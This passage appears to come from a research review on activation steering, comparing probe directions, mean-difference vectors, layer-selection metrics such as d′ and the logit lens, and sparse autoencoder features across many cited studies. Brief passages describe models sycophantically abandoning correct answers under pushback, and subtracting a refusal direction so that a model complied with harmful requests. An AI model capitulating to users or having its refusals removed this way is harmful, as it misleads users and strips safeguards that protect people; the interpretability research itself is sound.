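The steering effects above are changes in probabilities. Sadeghi and Becker also tested written answers, steering the models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions and grading the replies. On questions to which a model had given inconsistent wrong answers, steering with the mean difference increased "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe's direction worked about as well in Qwen (28 points) and Gemma (18), but less well in Llama (32). This was an easier test for the probe, however, because cross-validation had chosen probes with λ between 3τ and 32τ, which are closer to the mean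 difference than the best truthfulness probes are.

In Im and Li's free-text results, described earlier, the classifier's direction even outperformed the mean difference on average. But they used a fixed strength and did not compare the methods at equal side effects, so the classifier's vector may have steered more strongly. Fan and colleagues found that probe vectors needed about twenty times the strength of mean-difference vectors, so such a comparison depends heavily on the strength used.

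### Probes restricted to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured what the later layers respond to. They marked the tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and asked how a small push v changes the total probability of those tokens. To a first approximation the change is

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

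J converts a change in the activations into changes in the final logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Capacity, σ(Jv), is how strongly the push affects the output overall. Responsiveness, σ(r), is low when the concept's tokens have almost no probability in the current context, which is the same problem as the logit gap. Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is positive if the push favors the concept's tokens over others and negative if it suppresses them.

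Probe accuracy measures none of these factors. Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that low capacity reduced the effect of a mean-difference vector by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Ordinary probe directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean-difference vectors had 26% more than the probe directions.

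They used this to build "causal probes". For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the most capacity. While training the probe, they repeatedly projected it back onto those directions. They then steered free text from 16 neutral openings and had a judge grade how strongly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median steering score was 29% higher than with ordinary probes, with gains ranging from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently relied on some directions that slightly improved detection but had little effect on the output.

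Causal probes often only matched the mean difference, which is much easier to compute, so causal probes are most useful to someone who wants a single direction for both detection and steering.

### Choosing a layer

A researcher can steer with the mean difference and still use probes to choose the layer. Wang and colleagues tested this with emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer, they trained a probe to detect the emotion in the input. They separately measured how much adding a vector at that layer changed the emotion of the generated text, as scored by an outside classifier. Depth in the table runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

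| Model | Depth of best probe | Depth of best steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The best probe was 7 to 10 layers away from the best steering layer in every model. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided to count this as a separation if the peaks were at least five layers apart or the correlation was below 0.30. The results met only the first criterion. Layers with better probes tended to steer somewhat better, but the top of the probe ranking was misleading. The top of the ranking was also misleading in the made-up table of five candidates at the start, where the correlation was 0.4.

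In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer, but steering with a joy vector there raised the classifier's joy probability by only 0.02, about as much as a random vector did. Steering at layer 18, the best single layer for joy, raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much. Wang and colleagues emphasize a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The test used 30 prompts, and even at layer 18 the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

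A vector added at the last layer can change the logits only directly, because no later layers process it. The last layer is therefore usually a poor place to steer, whatever the probe's accuracy. The accuracy curve was also nearly flat near its peak, as in Di Cicco's study of code correctness. The probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, which was also the best steering layer on average across the emotions. Choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would therefore have worked well in this model. In MiniCPM, the same rule would have picked a layer that is much too early, because probe accuracy peaks many layers before steering does.

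Wang and colleagues propose a formula that scores each layer by multiplying two quantities: how far its probe accuracy exceeds a threshold, and how many layers beyond a minimum remain after it. The formula picks the best steering layer in Qwen but is off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Because they fitted two numbers separately to each model to predict one layer, the miss in MiniCPM is more informative than the close matches in the other two models.

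They conclude that the best place to steer is between about 0.5 and 0.75 of a model's depth. This agrees with the middle layers many earlier studies chose, but the evidence comes from only three models, and MiniCPM adds little support. A joy vector at four of its layers had no detectable effect, with a gain of 0.02 and an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. If all the true effects are that small, the layer with the highest measured effect may rank first mostly because of noise.

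Speech recognition is another test because transcript errors are easy to count. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. At each layer, they trained probes to identify a speaker's group. They also added a vector that pushed the activations of the group with more errors toward those of the group with fewer.

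How well a layer's probe accuracy predicted its steering benefit depended on the model and the property. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the Spearman correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit was 0.004. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

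These figures are uncertain because steering barely improved recognition anywhere. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a closer look, the largest reduction in word error rate was 0.68 percentage points, from 11.96% to 11.27%, on only 36 recordings. When true effects are this small, the ranking of layers by benefit is very noisy, which pulls any correlation toward zero and may partly explain the zero in Whisper. The HuBERT result shows that a probe can sometimes narrow down a search, but nobody would have known beforehand that it would work there and fail in Whisper.

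### Properties that probes read and steering does not change

In some cases a probe is nearly perfect, yet steering has no visible effect at any layer or strength that researchers tried. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined Pythia language models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved at eight points in training. In every model, from the earliest version tested onward, a probe could read the answer to simple controlled tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.990.

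Xun then steered along the probe's direction and measured the change in the logit margin of the correct answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within the range of random directions. In four of the other five, the margin moved the wrong way. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance.

At unit strength, the largest effect anywhere was a change of 0.016 in the margin, which would move a choice between two equally likely answers from 50% to 50.4%. Measurement noise in the two largest models was about twice that size, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. Xun reports that stronger steering did not help either. But the study tested only the probe's direction, so its null results do not show whether steering with the mean difference would have worked.

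When every probe has an AUROC of at least 0.99, the scores differ too little for a researcher to use them to rank candidates.

The mean difference can also fail to steer a model. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B treats a loss differently once it is final. People often take more risk before a loss is final. They built a mean difference from 756 pairs of prompts, and it also separated final from open outcomes on new prompts. They added it at strengths from −50 to 150 while the model chose how much to bet and how much risk to take. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength.

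Here the direction tracks whether a loss is final, but steering is meant to change how the model bets. The model may represent the first without using it for the second. The unsteered data already suggested this. Within pairs of matching prompts, differences along the direction were almost uncorrelated with differences in the bet (0.07) or in the chosen risk (0.001). This check requires no steering. A correlation would not have proved that the vector would work, but the lack of one was a useful warning that it might not.

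### A case where the best-separated direction worked

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, give the most direct evidence for selecting by readability. They asked models factual questions and then objected to correct answers, for example with "I'm not convinced that's the right answer." Models often gave in and switched to a wrong answer. For each model, Aamir and Bin Adil computed the mean difference between exchanges where it gave in and those where it held firm, comparing only exchanges about the same question.

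The researchers set in advance a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for each direction, measured on questions not used to construct it. To test whether a direction affected the model's behavior, they removed it from the activations at every layer and counted how often the model still gave in on new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Change in wrong switches, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
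| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, cutting wrong switches by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The direction in the smallest model was statistically significant, so a researcher who checked only for significance would have accepted it. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction reads the signal predicts whether it affects behavior, while significance does not.

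That may be true, but three directions in three models are weak evidence for it. The models also differ in size and training, and either could explain the results. The 2.7-point difference between the two Qwen models is well within the uncertainty of the two estimates. A fourth direction, in Qwen2.5-14B, passed the threshold with 0.720. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that removing it would do nothing, but they never tested this because of the cost.

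The AUROC in this study also measures how well the mean difference itself separates the outcomes, not how well a separately trained probe does. The labels came from what the model did next, whereas Walsh and Barkett took theirs from the wording of the prompt. Both choices tie the score more closely to the model's behavior, and either could help explain why it was more useful here.

Low probe accuracy may thus be a reason to drop a candidate, even though high accuracy is no reason to trust it. Gao, Zhu and colleagues' *RAPTOR* (2026) trains probes and steers with their weight vectors, optionally skipping layers where the probe's accuracy falls below a threshold, such as 70% or 80%.

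### Judging steering by the probe's own reading

RAPTOR also illustrates a different problem, which arises after the selection. If w·h + b is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, adding αw/‖w‖ to h raises the score by exactly α‖w‖. To reach a chosen score g, one therefore sets

α = (g − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

Gao and colleagues used this formula to choose the steering strength for each prompt and layer. They targeted a probe probability of 0.9999 when steering toward a property and 0.0001 when steering away from it. The probability reached the target 100% of the time on each of the four datasets, in both directions.

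This result follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the probe's score is −2 and ‖w‖ is 0.5. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of 9.21, so the steering strength α has to be 22.4. Adding a vector of that length always brings the probe to the target probability, even if the direction has no effect on the later layers and the model writes the same text as before. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, but some cases needed as much as 249, which could easily ruin the output without lowering the success rate.

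A probe at a later layer is a somewhat better test, since the shift must at least persist through the layers in between. Bourrel and colleagues ran this test on their speech models. The middle column shows the share of recordings that a probe at a layer after the intervention assigned to the target group, without and with steering.

| Intervention | Read as target group | Change in word error rate (points) |
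|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teens toward forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT, Spanish toward English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 |
| Wav2Vec2, male toward female | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 |

The smallest shift in the probe's reading came with the largest improvement in recognition, and one of the nearly complete shifts came with slightly more errors. In Wav2Vec2, the shift had almost disappeared by the last layer, which could explain why the intervention did not help. In Whisper, the probe still assigned 96.5% of recordings to the target group at the end of the encoder, yet the transcripts hardly improved. A probe can therefore show that an intervention failed to reach the later layers, but even a lasting shift does not establish that behavior changed.

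The remedy is to score the output with something that was not used to build the vector or set its strength. Gao and colleagues, who acknowledge that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good text, ran such an evaluation. They steered the sentiment of replies to 100 neutral prompts about movies, three times each, and gave the texts to a language-model judge with the steering method hidden. The judge discarded invalid outputs, then graded the rest for sentiment, quality and naturalness. RAPTOR controlled sentiment better than a competing method that builds its vectors from many probes, and the quality was similar. This is much stronger evidence than the 100% success rate, but it covers only one property, and the comparison includes only cases where all outputs were valid.

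## Predicting steering from the geometry of activations

A freely trained probe can score well by using directions that have little effect on what the model writes. A simple alternative is to measure how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering vector itself. This requires no further runs of the model, because it uses only the activations already recorded to build the vector. Of all the signals that take little compute, this one has the best record so far, both for picking layers and for predicting which behaviors respond to steering.

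### The discriminability index

The usual measure of this separation is the discriminability index, d′. It is the distance between the two class averages along the mean difference, divided by the typical spread within a class. To compute it, one first gives every activation a position on the line through the two averages:

position of a = 2·(a − m)·v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the mean difference and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The average example with the property always lands at 1 and the average example without it at −1, so the distance between them is 2. Then

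d′ = 2 / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where var₊ and var₋ are the variances of the positions within each class.

Suppose three short-sighted answers have positions 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and three patient ones have positions −2, −1 and 0. The means are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The variances are 0.17 and 0.67, which average 0.42. The square root of that is 0.65, so d′ = 2/0.65, or about 3.1.

d′ is the separation d from the analysis of probes, with the mean difference as the reading direction. For normal distributions, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 3.1 to 0.99. Above that, AUROC can barely rise, but d′ still distinguishes a layer that scores 5 from one that scores 10. The same examples usually determine both the direction and the score, which makes d′ somewhat too high when there are few examples.

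### Which behaviors respond to steering

Braun and colleagues applied d′ to steering in 2025 to try to explain why steering vectors are unreliable. They built vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and measured the change in the logit difference on 500 new questions per dataset. About a third of the answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

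A second measure, directional agreement, also predicted steering success. It is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. Because the steering vector is the average of these differences, it represents the pairs well only if they all differ in about the same direction.

How well steering worked depended more on the behavior than on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. The researchers built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. But all seven kinds worked about equally well on average, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others.

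*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a similar relationship in six newer models and 38 datasets. Its metric, a relative of d′, is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance in all directions. Steerability was measured as the slope of the logit difference as steering strength increases, and its correlation with the metric was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model.

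They also removed the average differences between datasets, which left mostly variation between layers. The ordinary correlation was 0.74 and the rank correlation 0.56. When they removed the differences between layers instead, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.72. Separation may therefore be better at ranking behaviors than at ranking layers for one behavior. All of these results come from multiple-choice logits.

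### Choosing a layer with d′

Hundia and colleagues tested whether d′ can replace a search over layers. For each of five behaviors and three models, they ran all 110 combinations of layer and strength. They then checked how well a researcher would have done by trying only the layer with the highest d′, which takes five steered runs, or the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15. They still used validation data to choose the strength and to choose among the three layers.

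For free text, they had each model answer prompts under two opposite instructions, such as always agreeing with the user and always putting accuracy first. They built three kinds of vectors, from the average over the response tokens, from the last response token, and from the last prompt token. The table gives the median recovery over the 15 combinations of behavior and model.

| Test and activations used for the vector | Highest-d′ layer | Best of the top three |
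|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

When activations were averaged over response tokens, d′ predicted steering at least as well for free text as for multiple choice. Both the vector and its d′ came from written answers here, so this result is consistent with the evidence that multiple-choice scores predict free text poorly.

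Some results were much worse than the medians. In multiple choice, the highest-d′ layer recovered less than 60% of the available gain in 4 of the 15 cases. For hallucination on Llama 3.1, steering at that layer raised the share of hallucinated answers from 36% to 48%, while the layer from the full search reached 80%. In free text, results were worst for survival instinct. On Llama, the best of three layers raised the survival instinct score from 0.23 to 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the full search.

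d′ predicted the best layer least well for vectors from the last response token. On Qwen3.5-9B, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30 for three of the behaviors, but steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. Even the best of the three layers with the highest d′ gave a corrigibility score of only 0.60, when 0.93 was possible.

The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions and 32 free-text prompts, so many of the differences between layers are within the noise. The full search chose from 110 candidates using equally small validation sets, so it may have missed the best layer. That would make the recovery figures slightly too high.

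All the steering was toward the behavior, so steering for hallucination succeeded when the models made more things up. Raj's interventions failed to make models hallucinate less, and a high d′ might not have helped him.

Hundia and colleagues' data also allow a rough check of whether d′ predicts which behaviors are worth steering. In multiple choice, the three behaviors with a maximum d′ of 5 or more gained an average of 0.48 from the full search, while the two with a maximum of 2.5 or less gained 0.20. This pattern did not hold in free text with averaged tokens, where hallucination had a maximum d′ of only 1.7 to 3.1 but gained 0.72 on average, while sycophancy had 4.0 to 6.9 and gained 0.51. A higher d′ also doesn't mean that one way of building vectors is better than another. Vectors from the last prompt token had values of up to 29, far above those from averaged response tokens, probably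 because two opposite instructions are easy to tell apart before the model has written anything. Yet choosing layers by d′ was less reliable for these vectors.

### Comparison with a random layer

Hundia and colleagues did not report how well steering at a random or fixed layer would have worked. On Llama and Qwen, nearly all the best layers for multiple-choice questions were between 11 and 18, so always steering at layer 14 might also have recovered much of the gain.

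Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, did include a random choice, and their results are less favorable to d′. They steered five models on six personality traits and measured the average probability of the intended answer. One of their rules picks the layer with the largest discriminability D, the share of the total variance along the steering vector that lies between the two classes. If the classes are the same size, then

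D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so D ranks layers in the same order as d′ when both use the same activations. LayerNavigator, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, adds directional agreement to D. TopoSteer, the researchers' own method, prefers layers where the differences between paired examples vary widely. The table shows the results for steering at one layer, in percent.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Highest D | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
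|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

The layer with the highest D did worse than a random one on three of the five models. On Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B, no method gained as much as one point over no steering, so a better choice of layer could have helped only a little. The results for Llama 8B and Qwen 3B are stronger evidence against choosing a layer by D. On Llama 8B, TopoSteer gained almost 6 points, while the layer with the highest D gained 2. On Qwen 3B, a variant of TopoSteer that uses the directions of the differences but not their lengths reached 71.8%, while the layer with the highest D did worse than no steering.

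The results may disagree because Nguyen and colleagues used a steering strength of α = 1 at every layer, while Hundia and colleagues tuned α for each layer. A layer may be a good place to steer but need a larger α. Another possible reason is that Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers, where steering rarely works, so they could not choose one of those layers by mistake when using d′. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

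### Predicting success on individual answers

Someone steering a model may also want to know whether a particular answer came out as intended. Braun suggested that an activation's position on the line could indicate this, with positive values meaning the behavior is present. Hundia and colleagues tested this by running each finished answer through the unsteered model and checking the sign of its activation's position. They compared the signs with the actual outcomes using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing.

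On multiple-choice questions, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination, the three behaviors with a high d′. For survival instinct and sycophancy, it was between −0.07 and 0.30.

The method mostly failed in free text, even where d′ was high. For hallucination vectors from the last prompt token, d′ was at least 14 in every model, but the correlations were 0.18, 0.07 and 0.00. Hundia and colleagues point out that these vectors came from activations before the answer, while the test used activations from the answer itself. With about 30 answers per test, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.36 in either direction, so the tests could have missed a weak relationship but would have detected a reliable one.

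### A predictor based on the logit lens

Billa takes a different approach with the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main component is the logit-lens score introduced earlier, the share of prompts on which the correct next token already ranks first at a given layer. The idea is that a steering vector v works by changing the logits, and that its effect is roughly additive:

logits(h + v) ≈ logits(h) + logits(v)

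where each term applies the unembedding to the vector in brackets. If the logits of v favor the intended token, adding v should make that token more likely. This approximation ignores whatever the later layers do with v, so it should work best near the end of the model.

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 reported earlier are between the highest score at any layer and the largest steering effect, across pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia on five models. Across the layers of a model, the correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

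Part of the correlation across concepts comes from those with scores near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 on the other three models. The score also failed to predict the effect of steering for even and odd numbers. It was 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd" in the logits of the steering vector.

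The correlation across layers partly reflects depth, since both the score and the steering effect rise toward the end of the model. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation over all tasks and layers was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51. Billa also measured how much random pushes at each layer change the output. This measure does not depend on any particular steering vector, yet it correlated with the steering effect almost as strongly, at −0.71.

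A fixed rule is therefore a fairer comparison than the middle layer, where steering had no effect on these tasks. The table shows recovery on Gemma-2-2B, calculated from Billa's results. The lens column leaves out the final layer, where the scores are unreliable. When Billa included it, the lens selected that layer for geography and recovered only 0.1%.

| Task | Layer chosen by the lens | Always the second-to-last layer |
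|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 100% | 100% |
| Transforming a word | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Analogies | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 92% |
| Geography | 100% | 79% |

The lens is better, but only on two of the five tasks.

The method's main limit is that it needs a known correct token. The prompt "Paris is the capital of" has one, but a sycophantic reply can begin with almost any word. Hundia and colleagues say this is why they prefer d′, which works for any behavior with contrasting examples. Billa suggests using the first token of a longer answer, or the total probability of a set of suitable tokens, but has not tested either systematically.

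Using the lens to choose a layer might work poorly for broader behaviors. On Gemma-2-2B, its score is zero in the first 16 of 26 layers for all five tasks, so this method always selects a late layer. But Hundia and colleagues found that their best multiple-choice layers on Llama 3.1 were mostly between 11 and 18 out of 32.

Billa also tested one broader behavior, refusal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but used the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction instead of the logit lens. Across the eight layers he steered, separation and the steering effect correlated at 0.945. On three sample requests, the model still refused when he subtracted the direction at layer 0 but complied when he subtracted it at layer 13. These results are evidence for a measure like d′ more than for the logit lens.

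### Why separation along the steering vector might matter

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Adding v to an activation raises its position by 2, the distance between the class averages. If d′ is 3.1 and the classes follow bell curves, 6% of the examples without the property lie past the midpoint before v is added, and 94% do afterward. If d′ is 1, the shift is no larger than the ordinary variation within a class. The shares are then 31% and 69%, so many activations remain short of the midpoint even after v is added.

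A freely trained probe has no such connection to the push. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares the mean difference with the direction of greatest separation, as found by linear discriminant analysis. It used 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so few activations in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it was trained on. Across the 36 datasets, d′ along this direction had no significant correlation with d′ along the mean difference, and it changed little between datasets that were easy and hard to steer. Braun nevertheless concludes that separation predicts steering regardless of the direction used to measure it. The logistic regression results support that conclusion better than the discriminant analysis results do.

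Billa compares probe accuracy with steering more directly. A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but on the sequence task, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. However, the probe's accuracy means little if it had to separate the same groups that defined the steering vector. For the sequence task, those groups were 10 prompts with the answer "November" and 423 others, so always guessing "other" would be right 98% of the time.

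Bhattarai and Alhanai tested another part of the explanation, that good separation is a sign of an accurate steering vector. They generated artificial activations from one true direction and many irrelevant ones, then computed the mean difference as usual. Their separation measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. But they assumed that such a direction exists, and their experiment included no later layers that could respond to it.

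It is still a conjecture that the later layers of a real model use the separated direction to produce the behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, caution that their evidence is correlational, and a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering. Good separation does not always mean good steering, since Walsh and Barkett's vector separated final losses from open ones on new prompts but did not change how the model bet. None of these studies includes the test that would be most useful in practice, which is to compare d′ with probe accuracy for choosing layers while tuning the steering strength at each layer.

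Even if the conjecture is right, d′ is a poor way to choose between directions at the same layer. It would favor the best probe, which Sadeghi and Becker found was usually worse for steering than the mean difference. The evidence for d′ as a selection tool comes from comparing layers or behaviors, with every vector built the same way.

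## Choosing sparse autoencoder features to steer with

Public catalogs such as Neuronpedia give short labels to many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Someone who wants a model to write about hair can search for "hair" and steer with whatever feature the search returns.

Checking all of these features by steering with them is impractical. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing 100 features took 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs. Even at the faster rate, testing the 16,384 features of a single autoencoder would take more than three months. Researchers therefore usually rely on a feature's label as a proxy.

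### What a feature's label describes

To label a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model briefly describes what they have in common. This procedure depends only on the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that determines which inputs activate the feature. Steering uses a direction from the other half, the decoder, so the label describes what activates the feature rather than how steering with it changes the model's output.

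*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 that is active on the word "primary" and whose direction also points toward tokens such as "primary" and "Primary". When steered with this feature at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son". At high strength, it wrote "school" over and over. The feature seems to indicate to later layers that the word "primary" has just appeared, so the model writes what usually follows that word.

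A feature at layer 22 behaves in the opposite way. Its direction favors "hair" and "hairs", but none of the tokens that activate it most are on its list of favored tokens. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". Someone choosing features by the texts that activate them would probably have missed this one and might have chosen the one for "primary".

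### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. They also find the token that activates the feature most in each of 20 to 100 sentences. Then

input score = (activating tokens that are on the list) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They look up whichever of the 20 listed tokens now ranks highest for the next position and compute

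P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The rank hardly matters in practice. With 256,000 tokens, being ranked 100th multiplies p by 0.9996. The score is therefore nearly the same as the probability that the push gives to the feature's best token. It is 0.000005 for the "primary" feature and 0.81 for the "hair" feature.

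In a random sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of features in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of those in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

Arad and colleagues then had the models write 20 tokens after each of 50 openings and counted how often a listed token appeared. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random changed it little. Among late-layer features, filtering raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the filter does more than pick late layers. But the listed tokens are the same 20 that the output score uses, so this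 test does not show whether the text is about the concept.

Features that score high on both measures need extra care. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it produced text about "lenses". Another favors "mission" but produced "statement". In both cases, as with "primary", the model wrote words that often follow the concept.

### Results on AxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) provides a more independent test. A language-model judge gives each steered reply three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, fits the user's instruction and is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues found that SAE features steered poorly.

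Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and added their filter. The first four rows of the table are the results Wu and colleagues reported. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that learns from examples of each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
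| SAE features, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In Arad and colleagues' own tests, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They report a nearly threefold improvement because they compare their filtered result with the original test. The rest of that improvement came from repeating the test, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge's grades vary. Asking the model to write about the concept still worked about twice as well as the filtered features.

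The comparison with other methods also gives the filter an advantage. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so discarding a feature appears to remove its concept from the average. The other methods' averages include all the concepts, even any that are hard for every method. The result therefore shows that the output score can identify concepts whose assigned feature works, but not how much a researcher would gain by using the score to choose among several features for one concept, which is the more common problem.

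### Why a score from one prompt works here

The output score measures a feature's effect on the next token for a single prompt. Such effects often don't reach the generated text because steering doesn't close the logit gap between the promoted token and the top token. The output score is less prone to this problem because it uses very strong steering and measures a probability rather than a change in logits or rank. A feature that scores 0.8 has closed the gap on that prompt, while one that only lifts "hair" from rank 100,000 to rank 1,000 correctly scores near zero.

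The score also suits the target behavior, because the model only has to write a word such as "hair", and that concept, like a cheerful tone, can appear in almost any sentence. Sycophancy can't be matched to a list of words in this way. Finally, the filter only has to separate features that have an effect from those that have almost none, which is easier than ranking the good ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues provide some support for this last explanation with a selection rule that ignores the concept altogether. For the k most likely next tokens, they compute

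C = −(1/k)·Σ log p_i

and subtract its value without steering from its value with steering. They use k = 1, so the rule only considers how likely the top token is, whichever token that may be. If steering raises the top probability from 20% to 90%, C falls from 1.61 to 0.11, a change of −1.50. They select the features with the largest changes in either direction. A feature that made "the" almost certain would do as well under this rule as one that made "hair" almost certain.

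The rule nevertheless did better than the output score on all three models they tested.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These averages amount to gains of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score. Wang, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 52.52%, possibly because they averaged the percentage gains of individual autoencoders.

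Part of the advantage may come from the winner's curse. The researchers formed sets of different sizes, some with only one feature per direction, steered with each set, and kept the best one for each autoencoder. They then used the output score to select a set of the same size. A fairer comparison would choose the set size using some concepts and test both selection rules on other concepts.

The advantage, if it holds up, suggests that many features fail because they barely affect the output. Capacity, Shafran and Geva's measure of how strongly a push changes the output regardless of direction, could explain why a rule that doesn't use the concept works. But such a rule doesn't test whether the change is the one the researcher wants, so it is safest as a first filter.

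### Steering with many features at once

For a broad behavior such as toxicity, researchers often combine many features. They run the model on examples with and without the behavior, score each feature by how differently it activates on the two groups, and sum the k highest-scoring features, weighted by their average activations. This procedure selects features by what activates them, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor guide to choosing single features.

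Such scores seem to work better for choosing sets of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four of them on two models and three tasks: controlling positive or negative sentiment, reducing toxicity, and handling conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge. All four did better than the ordinary mean difference in five of the six combinations of model and task, and slightly worse in the sixth, knowledge conflicts on Gemma-2-2B. This may be because a few features that steer badly matter less in a large set.

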